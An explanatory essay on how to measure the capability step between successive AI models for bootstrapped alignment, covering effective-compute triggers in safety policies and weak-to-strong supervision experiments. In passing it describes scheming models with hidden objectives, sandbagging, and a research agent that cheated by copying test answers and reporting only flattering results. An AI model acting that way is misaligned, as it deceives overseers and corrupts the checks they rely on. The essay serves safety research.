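# Units for Measuring the Capability Step Between Successive AI Models

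## Why the step between AI models needs a unit

Most new AI models can do more than the ones they replace. The capability step is the difference in ability between a model and its immediate successor, and researchers have no agreed unit for it. They compare models by the computation used to train them, ratings from head-to-head contests, the length of the tasks the models can finish, combined scores on many tests, and how fast and in how many copies the models run. The same step can look huge on one of these measures and ordinary on another.

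Measuring the step between successive models matters a great deal for bootstrapping, one of the main plans for aligning very capable AI, or getting it to reliably do what people intend. In bootstrapping, each trusted model helps oversee and align the next, stronger one. This works only while each step is small enough for the checking to remain reliable, which is hard to judge without a way to measure the step.

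### The bootstrapping argument

In *Alignment MVP* (2022), Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, compared this idea to a minimal viable product (MVP), the least a company can build that is already useful. Leike's version is an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems. Leike argued that it need not be smarter than the best human experts, because machines work faster and try more things in parallel, and because evaluating an idea is often easier than coming up with it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith added in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that if humans could build an aligned superintelligence without help, they could also build this kind of research assistant, which is no harder.

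*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan as a sequence. Developers start with an Agent 0 that is not scheming, meaning it does not pursue a hidden objective. Many instances of Agent 0 work with human researchers to study how to align Agent 1 and to produce a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developers deploy Agent 1, which then helps assess Agent 2. The process repeats with later agents, and humans hand over more of the work as the agents improve.

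The whole sequence depends on each capability step being small. Bowkis and colleagues hope that if the "capability gap remains small at each stage" (their term for the capability step), the current agent will be able to do the research needed to align the next one. Testing this requires a way to measure the step and some idea of the size at which checking breaks down. Leike's later essay, *Alignment is not solved* (2026), relies on the same condition. Leike, by then at Anthropic, expects the automated alignment researcher to arrive through many incremental improvements, so that developers can adapt their safeguards as they go. He also writes that current methods would stop working the same way once people no longer understand what the models are doing on many tasks.

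Experiments give the condition some support. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on answers from weaker ones. On chess puzzles, a strong model learned well from a slightly weaker teacher and badly from a much weaker one, and a chain through two models of intermediate size, each teaching the next, worked better than a single jump. The same chain brought only small improvements on language tasks and none on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. In those two settings, training had recovered no smaller a share of the strong model's advantage when the gap between teacher and student was larger, so smaller steps had little to fix. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger alignment gains when teacher and student are close in size, as when a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside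 a network) learns from another of 7 billion instead of one of 1.5 billion. Both papers study teaching, which is not quite the same as checking, and both measure distance by the models' size or training compute. Step size matters at least sometimes, and how much it matters seems to depend on the task.

A case closer to real development came in August 2026. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* describes using Claude Sonnet 5 to repair alignment failures in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score on the safety tests, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's own alignment training. Anthropic ranks Sonnet 5 as the weaker model using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one number, but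 the announcement uses the index only to put the two models in order. One success at a step of unstated size is encouraging, but it doesn't show developers how much larger the next step could safely be.

People who argue about bootstrapping already use units, mostly without defending them. Joshua Clymer, in the discussion under *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), measures steps in working time. Clymer imagines an AI that faithfully imitates a top researcher for three months of work. Copies of it build and check an imitation good for six months, which leads to one good for twelve, and so on up to decades. Clymer says each shift is small and "the smallness is important", because a checker facing a slight shift mostly has to rule out that the next model is faking its good behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such plans, answered with steps in IQ. He described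 people of IQ 60 controlling people of IQ 80, who control people of IQ 100, and so on up to 140, until the first group is supposedly in charge of a government. Clymer replied that the people at the bottom never control those at the top, because control lapses along the way and is replaced by trust, extended one step at a time. Whether or not that reply succeeds, the plan sounds far less sensible when its steps are measured in IQ points than in doublings of working time.

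### The step and the gap are different quantities

In Yudkowsky's ladder, each group faces the next without help, but a real overseer would have help. The overseer is the human, model or team that judges the stronger model's work, together with its tools and time. An old model with ten copies of itself, a week to work and a machine for running code is a better judge than the old model alone.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) builds a training method on this. A human expert *H* calls on several copies of the current model *X*, forming a team written Amplify<sup>*H*</sup>(*X*). As long as the team solves problems better than one copy can, *X* can learn from the team, and the improved *X* then makes for a better team. Even an unreliable AI assistant can help. In Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language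 Models* (2022), people who chatted with one did substantially better on two question-answering tests than the assistant alone, and better than they did unaided. Later set-ups are more elaborate. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings and a server that scored its ideas.

Such help has limits, because some work has to happen in order. A commenter in the discussion with Clymer objected that a crowd of three-month workers cannot in general do what one six-month worker does. Help also does not always narrow the gap between the overseer and the successor. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI agents can produce so much research that reviewers hurry, and that training for human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. A successor only slightly more able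 than its predecessor could therefore still get bad work past the people and models checking it.

Bootstrapping depends on the oversight-relevant gap, which is the difference between overseer and overseen, measured by how often the overseer still judges correctly. As an example with invented numbers, suppose model A oversees model B, and B later oversees model C. Each time, testers collect 200 answers from the stronger model, half of them right and half wrong, and they know which are which. The overseer has to sort them. A sorts 190 of B's answers correctly, or 95%. B, with the same tools and the same hour, sorts 140 of C's answers correctly, or 70%. Guessing would get about 50%, so the margin over chance has fallen from 45 percentage points to 20. Suppose also that a benchmark index rises by ten points from A to B and by ten again from B to C. The two steps are equal on the index, but the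 overseer's error rate has risen from 5% to 30%.

If ten copies of B get a week and accuracy rises to 90%, the gap shrinks even though the step from B to C hasn't changed. The single percentage also doesn't show which kind of mistake B made. Its 60 original mistakes could be 60 good answers rejected, which wastes effort, or 60 bad answers accepted, which can let a flawed model through.

Developers can measure the gap between two models directly, without a unit, only if someone knows the right answers to the test tasks. For now, researchers can find tasks with known answers. Anthropic's 2022 design uses tasks that specialists can do and unaided non-specialists cannot, and treats the specialists' answers as correct. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research projects whose results came out after the model's training data ends. Neither method provides answers for work beyond every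 human expert, which is the work people most want bootstrapping for. For that work, a developer would have to infer the gap from something easier to measure.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Whether such an inference works depends partly on the measure's type of scale. The usual classification comes from the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens. An ordinal scale gives only order. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts. A ratio scale also has a true zero, which makes "twice as much" meaningful. Celsius is an interval scale. Going from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same rise as going from 20 °C to 30 °C, but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because Celsius places its zero at the freezing point of water. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero. On it, 20 °C is about 293 K and 10 °C about 283 K, so the warmer temperature is about 3.5% hotter.

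Exam marks mostly work as an ordinal scale, though they look like a ratio scale. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has trustworthy intervals, and gives the example of two people who score 6 and 4 out of 10 on a maths test. The first has 50% more marks and is probably better at maths, but it would be silly to call that person 50% better.

More formally, scales differ in which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. An ordinal scale allows any change that keeps the order. An interval scale allows only multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and a ratio scale allows only the multiplication. Suppose three models score 10, 20 and 40. The second step looks twice as large as the first, but taking logarithms, which keeps the models in order, makes the steps equal. If the scores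 are only ordinal, both sets of numbers are equally valid, so we can't say which step was bigger.

It is often unclear which kind of scale a measure of AI provides. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives capability scores from item response theory as an example of an interval scale. Item response theory is a statistical model that places test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. But *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes an old dispute about such scores. Some researchers hold that any order-preserving change to the fitted scores yields an equally valid model, which would mean that the even spacing comes from the formula the modeller chose. Lewis makes the same complaint about IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by definition, and the rungs of Yudkowsky's ladder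 are also evenly spaced only by definition.

Bootstrapping requires more than ranking models by capability. A developer wants to reason that if checking worked for the last step, it should work for the next one, provided that step is no bigger. This reasoning is sound only if equal steps are equally hard for the overseer to check. The index in the invented example does not meet this condition, and would not even if it were a perfect interval scale for test performance.

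### Five candidates and what to ask of them

The measures in use fall into five groups:

- Effective compute is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms so that equal effective compute predicts equal performance.
- An Elo rating, a method borrowed from chess, is a score from pairwise contests in which a rating difference fixes the odds of winning, and researchers have used it to calculate how well chains of overseers would hold.
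- A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model should complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, according to a curve fitted to its test results.
- A benchmark index combines a model's scores on many tests into one number.
- Serial speed is how fast one copy of a model works compared with a human, and copy count is how many instances run at once.

Ryan Greenblatt's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, 2026) separates speed and number of copies from "qualitative capability", roughly how clever a single AI is. Greenblatt would rather hand safety work to AIs that are fast and numerous than to cleverer ones, and only when they are a bit above the minimum capability the work requires, because less capable AIs are generally easier to oversee on a given task. If that is right, a tenfold increase in speed and a large jump in cleverness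 may differ greatly in how hard they are to oversee, even if they raise output by the same amount.

A useful unit should tell a developer the size of a step before the successor is trained, or at least before it is used. Developers choose training compute in advance, whereas contests, task suites and benchmarks need a model to test. Testing between training and release is still very useful, but Greenblatt warns against even training AIs that the developer could not control, because a company under pressure might deploy a model it knew to be scheming.

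It also matters whether steps of equal size represent equal gains in capability, and whether they still do across generations of models. Tests saturate because they run out of tasks hard enough to tell strong models apart. Testers then write harder tasks, and someone has to join the old scale to the new one. Lewis compares this with attempts to put school tests for different ages on one scale, where the method used to join them can make children's progress appear to speed up or stall.

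Probably the most important question is whether the overseer's success falls as the measured step grows, and whether anyone has worked out how fast. Even a crude unit without proper intervals would be valuable if developers knew that oversight accuracy was 95% at one reading and 70% at another, and if that held for the next pair of models too. The chess and language results suggest that this relation may have to be worked out separately for each kind of task.

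Finally, the developer or the model can distort the number. Developers control elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, effort and budget used to bring out a model's ability, and putting too little effort into testing a successor makes the step look smaller. A model can lower its result by holding back or raise it by cheating. Anthropic knew that Claude, working as a research agent, could copy test answers from a remote server or report only its most flattering results, so it had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts from its alignment experiments. Opus 4.8 found cheating attempts in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but says this may not hold for future models.

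## Multiples of effective compute in company safety policies

Compute is the only one of the five candidate units that a developer can choose before a new model exists, which may be why companies used it when they first had to measure the step between models. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety policy with a plan to test models for dangerous abilities whenever effective compute had grown by a certain multiple. Each company has since removed the multiple from its policy.

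### Estimating effective compute

Effective compute puts models trained with different methods on one scale. To estimate a new model's effective compute, researchers choose a level of performance and work out how much compute an older method would need to reach it. The performance level is often a cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word in text it has not seen.

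In this example with invented numbers, one unit of compute is 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers train three models with an old method. One unit gives a loss of 2.50, four units give 2.40 and sixteen give 2.30. The developers then use four units with a new method and get 2.30. The old method needed sixteen units to reach that loss, so the new model has an effective compute of 16 units. This is a fourfold step in effective compute from the old four-unit model, with no increase in the compute actually used.

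In symbols, if *C* is the compute spent on the new model, and *C*<sub>old</sub>(*p*) and *C*<sub>new</sub>(*p*) are the amounts each method needs to reach performance *p*, then

*E* = *C* × *C*<sub>old</sub>(*p*) / *C*<sub>new</sub>(*p*).

Here that is 4 × 16/4 = 16. Because the terms multiply, a developer can get a fourfold step from four times the hardware, a method four times as efficient, or a factor of two in each.

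The effective compute of a new model with a loss of 2.25 would be harder to estimate. In the example, each doubling of compute under the old method lowers the loss by 0.05, so extending the trend gives 32 units, but nobody trained an old-method model that large. Estimates that span many years often rely on such extrapolation, since nobody wants to spend a modern budget on an outdated method.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Using more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on standard text-prediction tests, they found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

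### The fourfold, twofold and sixfold rules

Anthropic (2023) set the earliest of the three rules in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment on catastrophic risks. The company committed to testing a model for warning signs of the next danger level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. It would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and better tools.

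Anthropic designed its tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the level that set off the tests and the level it considered dangerous. With tests at every fourfold increase, a model just below the trigger at one test could have almost four times as much effective compute by the next, and would still be a factor of 1.5 short of the dangerous level. This reasoning concerns overshoot between tests and doesn't consider how well anyone could judge the stronger model's work. Anthropic thought the interval might need to shrink to twofold for more dangerous models.

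OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (December 2023) called for evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Three companies building similar models chose multiples of two, four and six within eight months of each other.

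The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold threshold but changed what it applied to. It required a full round of tests when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model fully tested. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, judged on automated tests in risky areas, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation gains. Anthropic counted the elicitation gains in months because it had no metric for them. The responsible scaling officer, who runs the policy, could also order tests at any time, and could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase if a model was just below a dangerous threshold.

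Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in the same revision. In an October 2024 entry in the policy's update log, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one area had never been designed to establish the buffer. Its methods could not predict buffers with confidence, so staff had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic considered the risk small while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The company could measure a sixfold increase in effective compute but could not predict with confidence what a model would be able to do after it, which is probably the most important fact in this history for anyone hoping to use effective compute as the unit for bootstrapping.

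Google DeepMind and OpenAI dropped their multiples in 2025. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind promised to test its most powerful models regularly, and to test any model that showed an exceptional increase in capabilities. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered every frontier model the company planned to release, along with smaller updates that brought unexpectedly large gains. Neither framework set a numerical threshold for these gains. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the fourfold trigger.

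### Thirty-five times a year

The 2024 policy also used effective compute to define the point at which AI has dramatically sped up AI research. Anthropic would consider this threshold met if it observed or projected the effective compute of the world's most capable model growing as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

That required an estimate of the average year, which Anthropic built from three factors. Compute spent on frontier models had grown about 4.2 times a year. Better algorithms were worth another 2.8 times, which is the figure from Ho and colleagues. Post-training enhancements, meaning fine-tuning, better prompting, tools and similar additions to a trained model, were worth a further 3 times. The product is

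4.2 × 2.8 × 3 = 35.28, or about 35 times a year.

Growth of this kind compounds, so two average years multiply effective compute by 35 × 35 = 1,225. Anthropic rounded this to about 1,000.

The same figures determine how often a fourfold test would come due. If effective compute grows by a factor of *r* each year, a step of size *k* takes ln *k* / ln *r* years. With *r* = 35, a twofold step takes 2.3 months, a fourfold step 4.7 months, and a sixfold step six months. At the accelerated pace in the threshold, these times halve, so a fourfold step takes about ten weeks.

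Anthropic hoped to finish each round of testing within about a month of the trigger. Effective compute grows by a factor of about 1.34 in a month at the ordinary pace, which is within the factor of 1.5 left in the 2023 buffer. At the accelerated pace it grows by about 1.8, which exceeds that margin.

The table shows how much these results depend on the post-training factor, which Anthropic labelled an "informal estimate".

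| Assumption | Growth per year | Time for a fourfold step | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's figures, post-training worth 3× | 35× | 4.7 months | about 1,200× |
| Post-training worth 2× | 24× | 5.3 months | about 550× |
| Post-training worth 5× | 59× | 4.1 months | about 3,500× |
| Compute and algorithms only | 12× | 6.8 months | about 140× |

Raising the guess from 2 to 5 shortens the time for a fourfold step by little more than a month, because the time depends only on the logarithm of the growth rate. But the two-year figure grows more than sixfold, because squaring the yearly rate squares any error in it. The fourfold rule was therefore fairly robust to a bad guess, unlike the thousandfold threshold.

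### Growing in two threefold stages

Commenters on an AI safety forum have argued over a possible loophole in the fourfold rule. If a developer increases a model's effective compute threefold, stops, and later increases it threefold again, neither stage reaches fourfold, so perhaps neither requires a test, even though the total increase is ninefold. The reply is that effective compute is defined by predicted performance, as the amount of compute the baseline method would need to match the current model. That amount is nine times the original, however many stages it took.

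The wording of the 2024 policy supports the reply, because the baseline is the last model that went through a full assessment. After the first stage, the model is at three times the baseline and needs no test. Partway through the second, it passes four times the baseline and needs one. This works only if the baseline stays fixed and the developer measures effective compute during training. A developer who checked only after the second stage would find a model at nine times the baseline, well past even the old sixfold buffer. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from text, but called the method an open research question.

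The reply is weaker when one of the stages comes after pretraining. Anthropic's 2023 definition counted improvements to both pretraining and fine-tuning. Its 2024 definition refers to the performance of "a pretrained model" and seems to cover fine-tuning only through the six-month trigger. If so, a threefold gain from pretraining and a threefold gain from fine-tuning, both within a few months, would set off neither trigger unless the responsible scaling officer stepped in. The same document's estimate of 35 times a year includes post-training gains. If the fourfold rule excludes them, the relevant pace is the one in the table's last row, where a fourfold step takes 6.8 months and the six-month trigger usually comes first.

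### A ratio of inputs

Raw compute is a true ratio scale, because zero operations means no training. Developers also know it in advance, and a scheming model cannot lower it afterwards by deliberately underperforming on a test. No other candidate unit has all three advantages.

Effective compute is harder to determine before training than raw compute, because the algorithmic factor has to come from measured performance. Developers can estimate it beforehand from small trial runs, but only by assuming that a method that saves compute at small scale saves the same proportion at large scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Estimates by Ho and colleagues imply that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations one at a time from small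 models and could account for less than a factor of 10 of this gain. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another factor of 10.

Most of the missing gain came from the move from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so a comparison between small models misses most of it. After accounting for this, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of nearly 7,000 times. They conclude that algorithmic progress for small models has been far slower than people assumed, and that measured efficiency depends strongly on the reference point. This makes effective compute less attractive as a unit, because two developers with different baselines could measure the same successor as a threefold step and a fivefold step without either making a mistake.

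Even if effective compute is measured perfectly, equal multiples of it need not make models harder to oversee by equal amounts. In the invented example, the steps from 1 to 4 units and from 4 to 16 both lower the loss by 0.10, but the loss doesn't show whether the second step makes mistakes harder to catch. Finding out requires an experiment that measures how the quality of supervision changes with effective compute, as OpenAI's weak-to-strong study did for a limited set of tasks. Without that relation, a fourfold rule tracks only the increase in effective compute.

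Post-training gains are also hard to express as a single multiple. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) estimates how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques it surveys, which include tool use and better prompting, were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. By this measure, one inexpensive technique could quickly move a model past a fourfold trigger. But each figure holds only for the kind of task the technique helps with. A calculator helps a model with arithmetic but not with poetry, for example, so averaging such gains into a single factor, such as 3, loses most of the information.

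Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. This can make a model far better at programming or mathematics while hardly changing how well it predicts ordinary text. An estimate based on cross-entropy loss would miss most of the step. Tests of the relevant skills would show the improvement, but the developer would need a new curve relating those skills to compute, and the curve may differ between skills.

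Inference compute, which is used to run a model after training, causes a similar problem. A model given an hour to reason solves problems that it would fail if given a minute. Its training compute is the same in both cases, so the change doesn't count as a step by that measure, though an overseer may find the hour-long answers much harder to check.

### The 2026 policies

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), uses a schedule instead of the fourfold trigger, and Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks. The policy sets no numerical threshold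 for "significantly".

The threshold for accelerated research remains, but its definition has changed. Anthropic now considers the threshold met when it observes or expects overall AI capabilities to progress at twice the baseline rate, and AI's own contribution to research is a plausible cause. The baseline is either the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the best rate it has actually seen without such help over at least three model generations, whichever is faster. Effective compute now appears only in an example. If a normal year brought three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, effective compute would grow ninefold, and a year at double the rate would bring roughly 81-fold growth.

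Readers had found the earlier wording ambiguous, and in April 2026 Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the rate of progress, not the productivity of its researchers. The policy separates the two because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double its results. The main objection to effective compute is similar.

By autumn people were arguing about whether the doubling had already happened. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI capabilities and risks, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report with access to unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, concluded from a related METR report that the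 threshold had been crossed (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

Anthropic agreed days later, on somewhat different grounds. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company said in a stock-market filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, in the system card (the technical report published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, but that it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card assessed a single model and the filing concerned the company's direction.

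If the rate of progress has doubled from the policy's illustrative ninefold a year, effective compute would grow between threefold and ninefold in the three to six months between scheduled Risk Reports. If it has doubled from the 2024 estimate of 35 times a year, effective compute would grow between sixfold and 35-fold. The analyses that Anthropic publishes between reports are meant to catch such large steps, and the company now judges whether a step is large enough to need one.

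## Supervising GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level model

The safety policies of 2023 and 2024 set their multiples of effective compute without any measurement of how supervision changes as the multiple grows. OpenAI published the first large experiment on that relation, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in December 2023. In it, Burns and colleagues used smaller models to teach larger ones. All the models came from one family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

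### The experiment

Every model in the family had the same general design and pretraining data as GPT-4. This avoids having to choose a baseline, because when the method stays the same, a ratio of raw compute is also a ratio of effective compute. The "GPT-2-level" model was a small member of this family, not the released GPT-2.

For each task, the researchers took four steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on half of the training examples, using the correct answers. This model is the weak supervisor.
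2. The supervisor labelled the other half, and its labels included its mistakes.
3. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the ceiling, which is the best the large model could be expected to do.

Burns and colleagues hoped the student would outperform its supervisor, even though training rewards it for matching the supervisor's labels, because a large pretrained model already has much of the relevant knowledge. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably has some grasp of whether code does what the user asked, so the supervisor only needs to draw that knowledge out.

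To measure how well this works, they defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. In a side experiment with image classifiers, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 network that classified 56.6% of the images correctly. One student reached 64.2%, and its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3, or about 42%. A student built on a less capable network reached 60.7% with a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of about 58%. The second student had a higher PGR because it recovered a larger share of its gap, but it classified fewer images correctly.

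Like the oversight-relevant gap, PGR can be calculated only where someone knows the correct answers. Here those answers are used to train the ceiling model and to grade all three models.

### Three kinds of task

Burns and colleagues ran the experiment on 22 standard language tasks, chess puzzles and the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The language tasks covered subjects such as ethics, science questions and the sentiment of reviews, and each required a choice between two labels. In chess, the model had to find the best next move. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, and developers use its predictions to train the chatbot.

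| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20% even across very wide gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% across small gaps | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | PGR stays roughly constant |

The same gap in compute therefore gives very different recovery on different tasks, and even the direction of the trend differs. A developer would conclude from the chess results alone that steps should be small, but might conclude from the language tasks alone that a bigger step does no harm. The reward-modelling results give no reason to expect that any step in the tested range would be small enough. This is a serious problem for effective compute as a unit for bootstrapping, since reward modelling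 is the closest of the three to how developers align chatbots.

In chess, some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model had solved with no puzzle training.

Fine-tuning the student first on the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people had preferred, raised PGR for reward modelling by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Stopping the training at the best moment brought PGR to between 30% and 40%, but finding that moment required correct answers, so a developer could not do this in practice.

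### Training the student to disagree

The largest improvement on language tasks came from a change to the training objective, which Burns and colleagues called an auxiliary confidence loss. Ordinary training pushes the student towards the supervisor's label. The new objective pushes it towards a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer

The weight α starts at zero and rises during the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Suppose the supervisor gives a 30% probability that an answer is correct, while the student's prediction leans towards "correct", which the method rounds up to 100%. With α at 0.75, the training target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. This target trains the student to label the answer correct, although the supervisor rated it as probably wrong.

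Adding an auxiliary confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small. According to OpenAI's announcement of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model with this method typically performs somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but the method does not yet work on ChatGPT preference data.

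The compute gap was the same before and after the change, so a limit on step size based on ordinary training would have been far too strict for these tasks. The method presumably works only where the student's own answers are already mostly right. That was plausible for the language tasks, because on many of them the largest models did about as well with five worked examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on correct answers.

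### Errors that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues' main caveat is that a small model's mistakes may not resemble human mistakes. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, because they learn from human text, so a model under human supervision might learn to reproduce its supervisors' judgments, including their errors. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students, which helps explain the good results but may not hold with human supervisors.

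To test how much the ease of copying the supervisor matters, the researchers added a sentence to each question stating the supervisor's verdict, which made copying trivial. Although the compute gap and the supervisor's accuracy stayed the same, average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss.

The researchers also built artificial supervisors with identical error rates but different kinds of mistakes. When the errors were random, students kept improving throughout training. When the supervisor mislabelled the longest questions, students quickly learned to make the same mistake. A bootstrapping developer would therefore need to know what kinds of errors the overseer makes as well as how many, and no measure of the step between two models includes the kinds of errors.

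The second caveat is that the pretraining data probably contained something close to the answers. Science questions like those in the tests are common online, but nobody has written down what a superhuman model might know. The image experiment was a partial check on this, because its students had seen no labels in pretraining and still recovered 42% and 58% of their gaps.

Burns and colleagues also listed the assumptions behind a full alignment plan built on this method. One is that pretrained models do not start out deceptive. Another is that the first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman, so weak supervision would have to bridge a gap of at most, "say", four orders of magnitude of effective compute. That is between six and seven of Anthropic's fourfold steps, and at the 35-fold yearly increase Anthropic estimated in 2024, models would cover it in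 about 2.6 years. The figure is only an illustration, but researchers rarely quantify the gap their method must cross. The experiment had covered gaps that wide, with results ranging from nearly zero to nearly 80%.

### Attempts at scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as its size or training data grows. Burns and colleagues left open whether such laws could reliably predict the results of weak supervision across many orders of magnitude. Such a law would let a developer estimate how much worse supervision becomes at a given capability step.

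Later work suggests that the formula would need at least one more variable, the number of examples the supervisor labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* had predicted that with unlimited labels the student would copy its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found this in language models trained on 8 billion to 512 billion tokens (pieces of words) of a teacher's output. A student larger than its teacher beat it only when the data was limited, and with enough data the student's error rose again until it matched the teacher's. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for simplified networks, where the student's gain depends on having an intermediate number of labelled examples, even if the student is clearly the larger model.

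The more mathematical papers derive scaling laws, but for systems much simpler than a language model. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that a student's error can follow a better scaling law than its teacher's in networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so that only the last layer learns. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes a similar earlier result by Ildiz and colleagues, with laws in both sample size and model size. Theorists also disagree on what makes a model "strong". Some use the number of random features, while in another study that *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes, the two models differ in the function their artificial neurons compute. A developer can't use any of these laws to predict the PGR for a fourfold step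 between two real models.

Experiments on newer open models have mostly stated the gap between models in parameter counts. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, going from 3 billion parameters to 7 billion brought much larger gains than going from 1.5 billion to 3 billion, though both steps roughly double the count. *EnsemW2S* (2025) repeated the comparison across sizes with Pythia models and combined several weak models into one supervisor. This consistently improved the results, except where the models were too small to learn much. In one two-label setting, the student sometimes recovered the entire performance gap. Combining supervisors, like adding the confidence loss, changes the result even when the capability step between the models stays the same.

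### Anthropic's automated researchers

The largest improvement came in 2026, when Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion on chat preferences, the kind of task on which OpenAI had done worst. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000.

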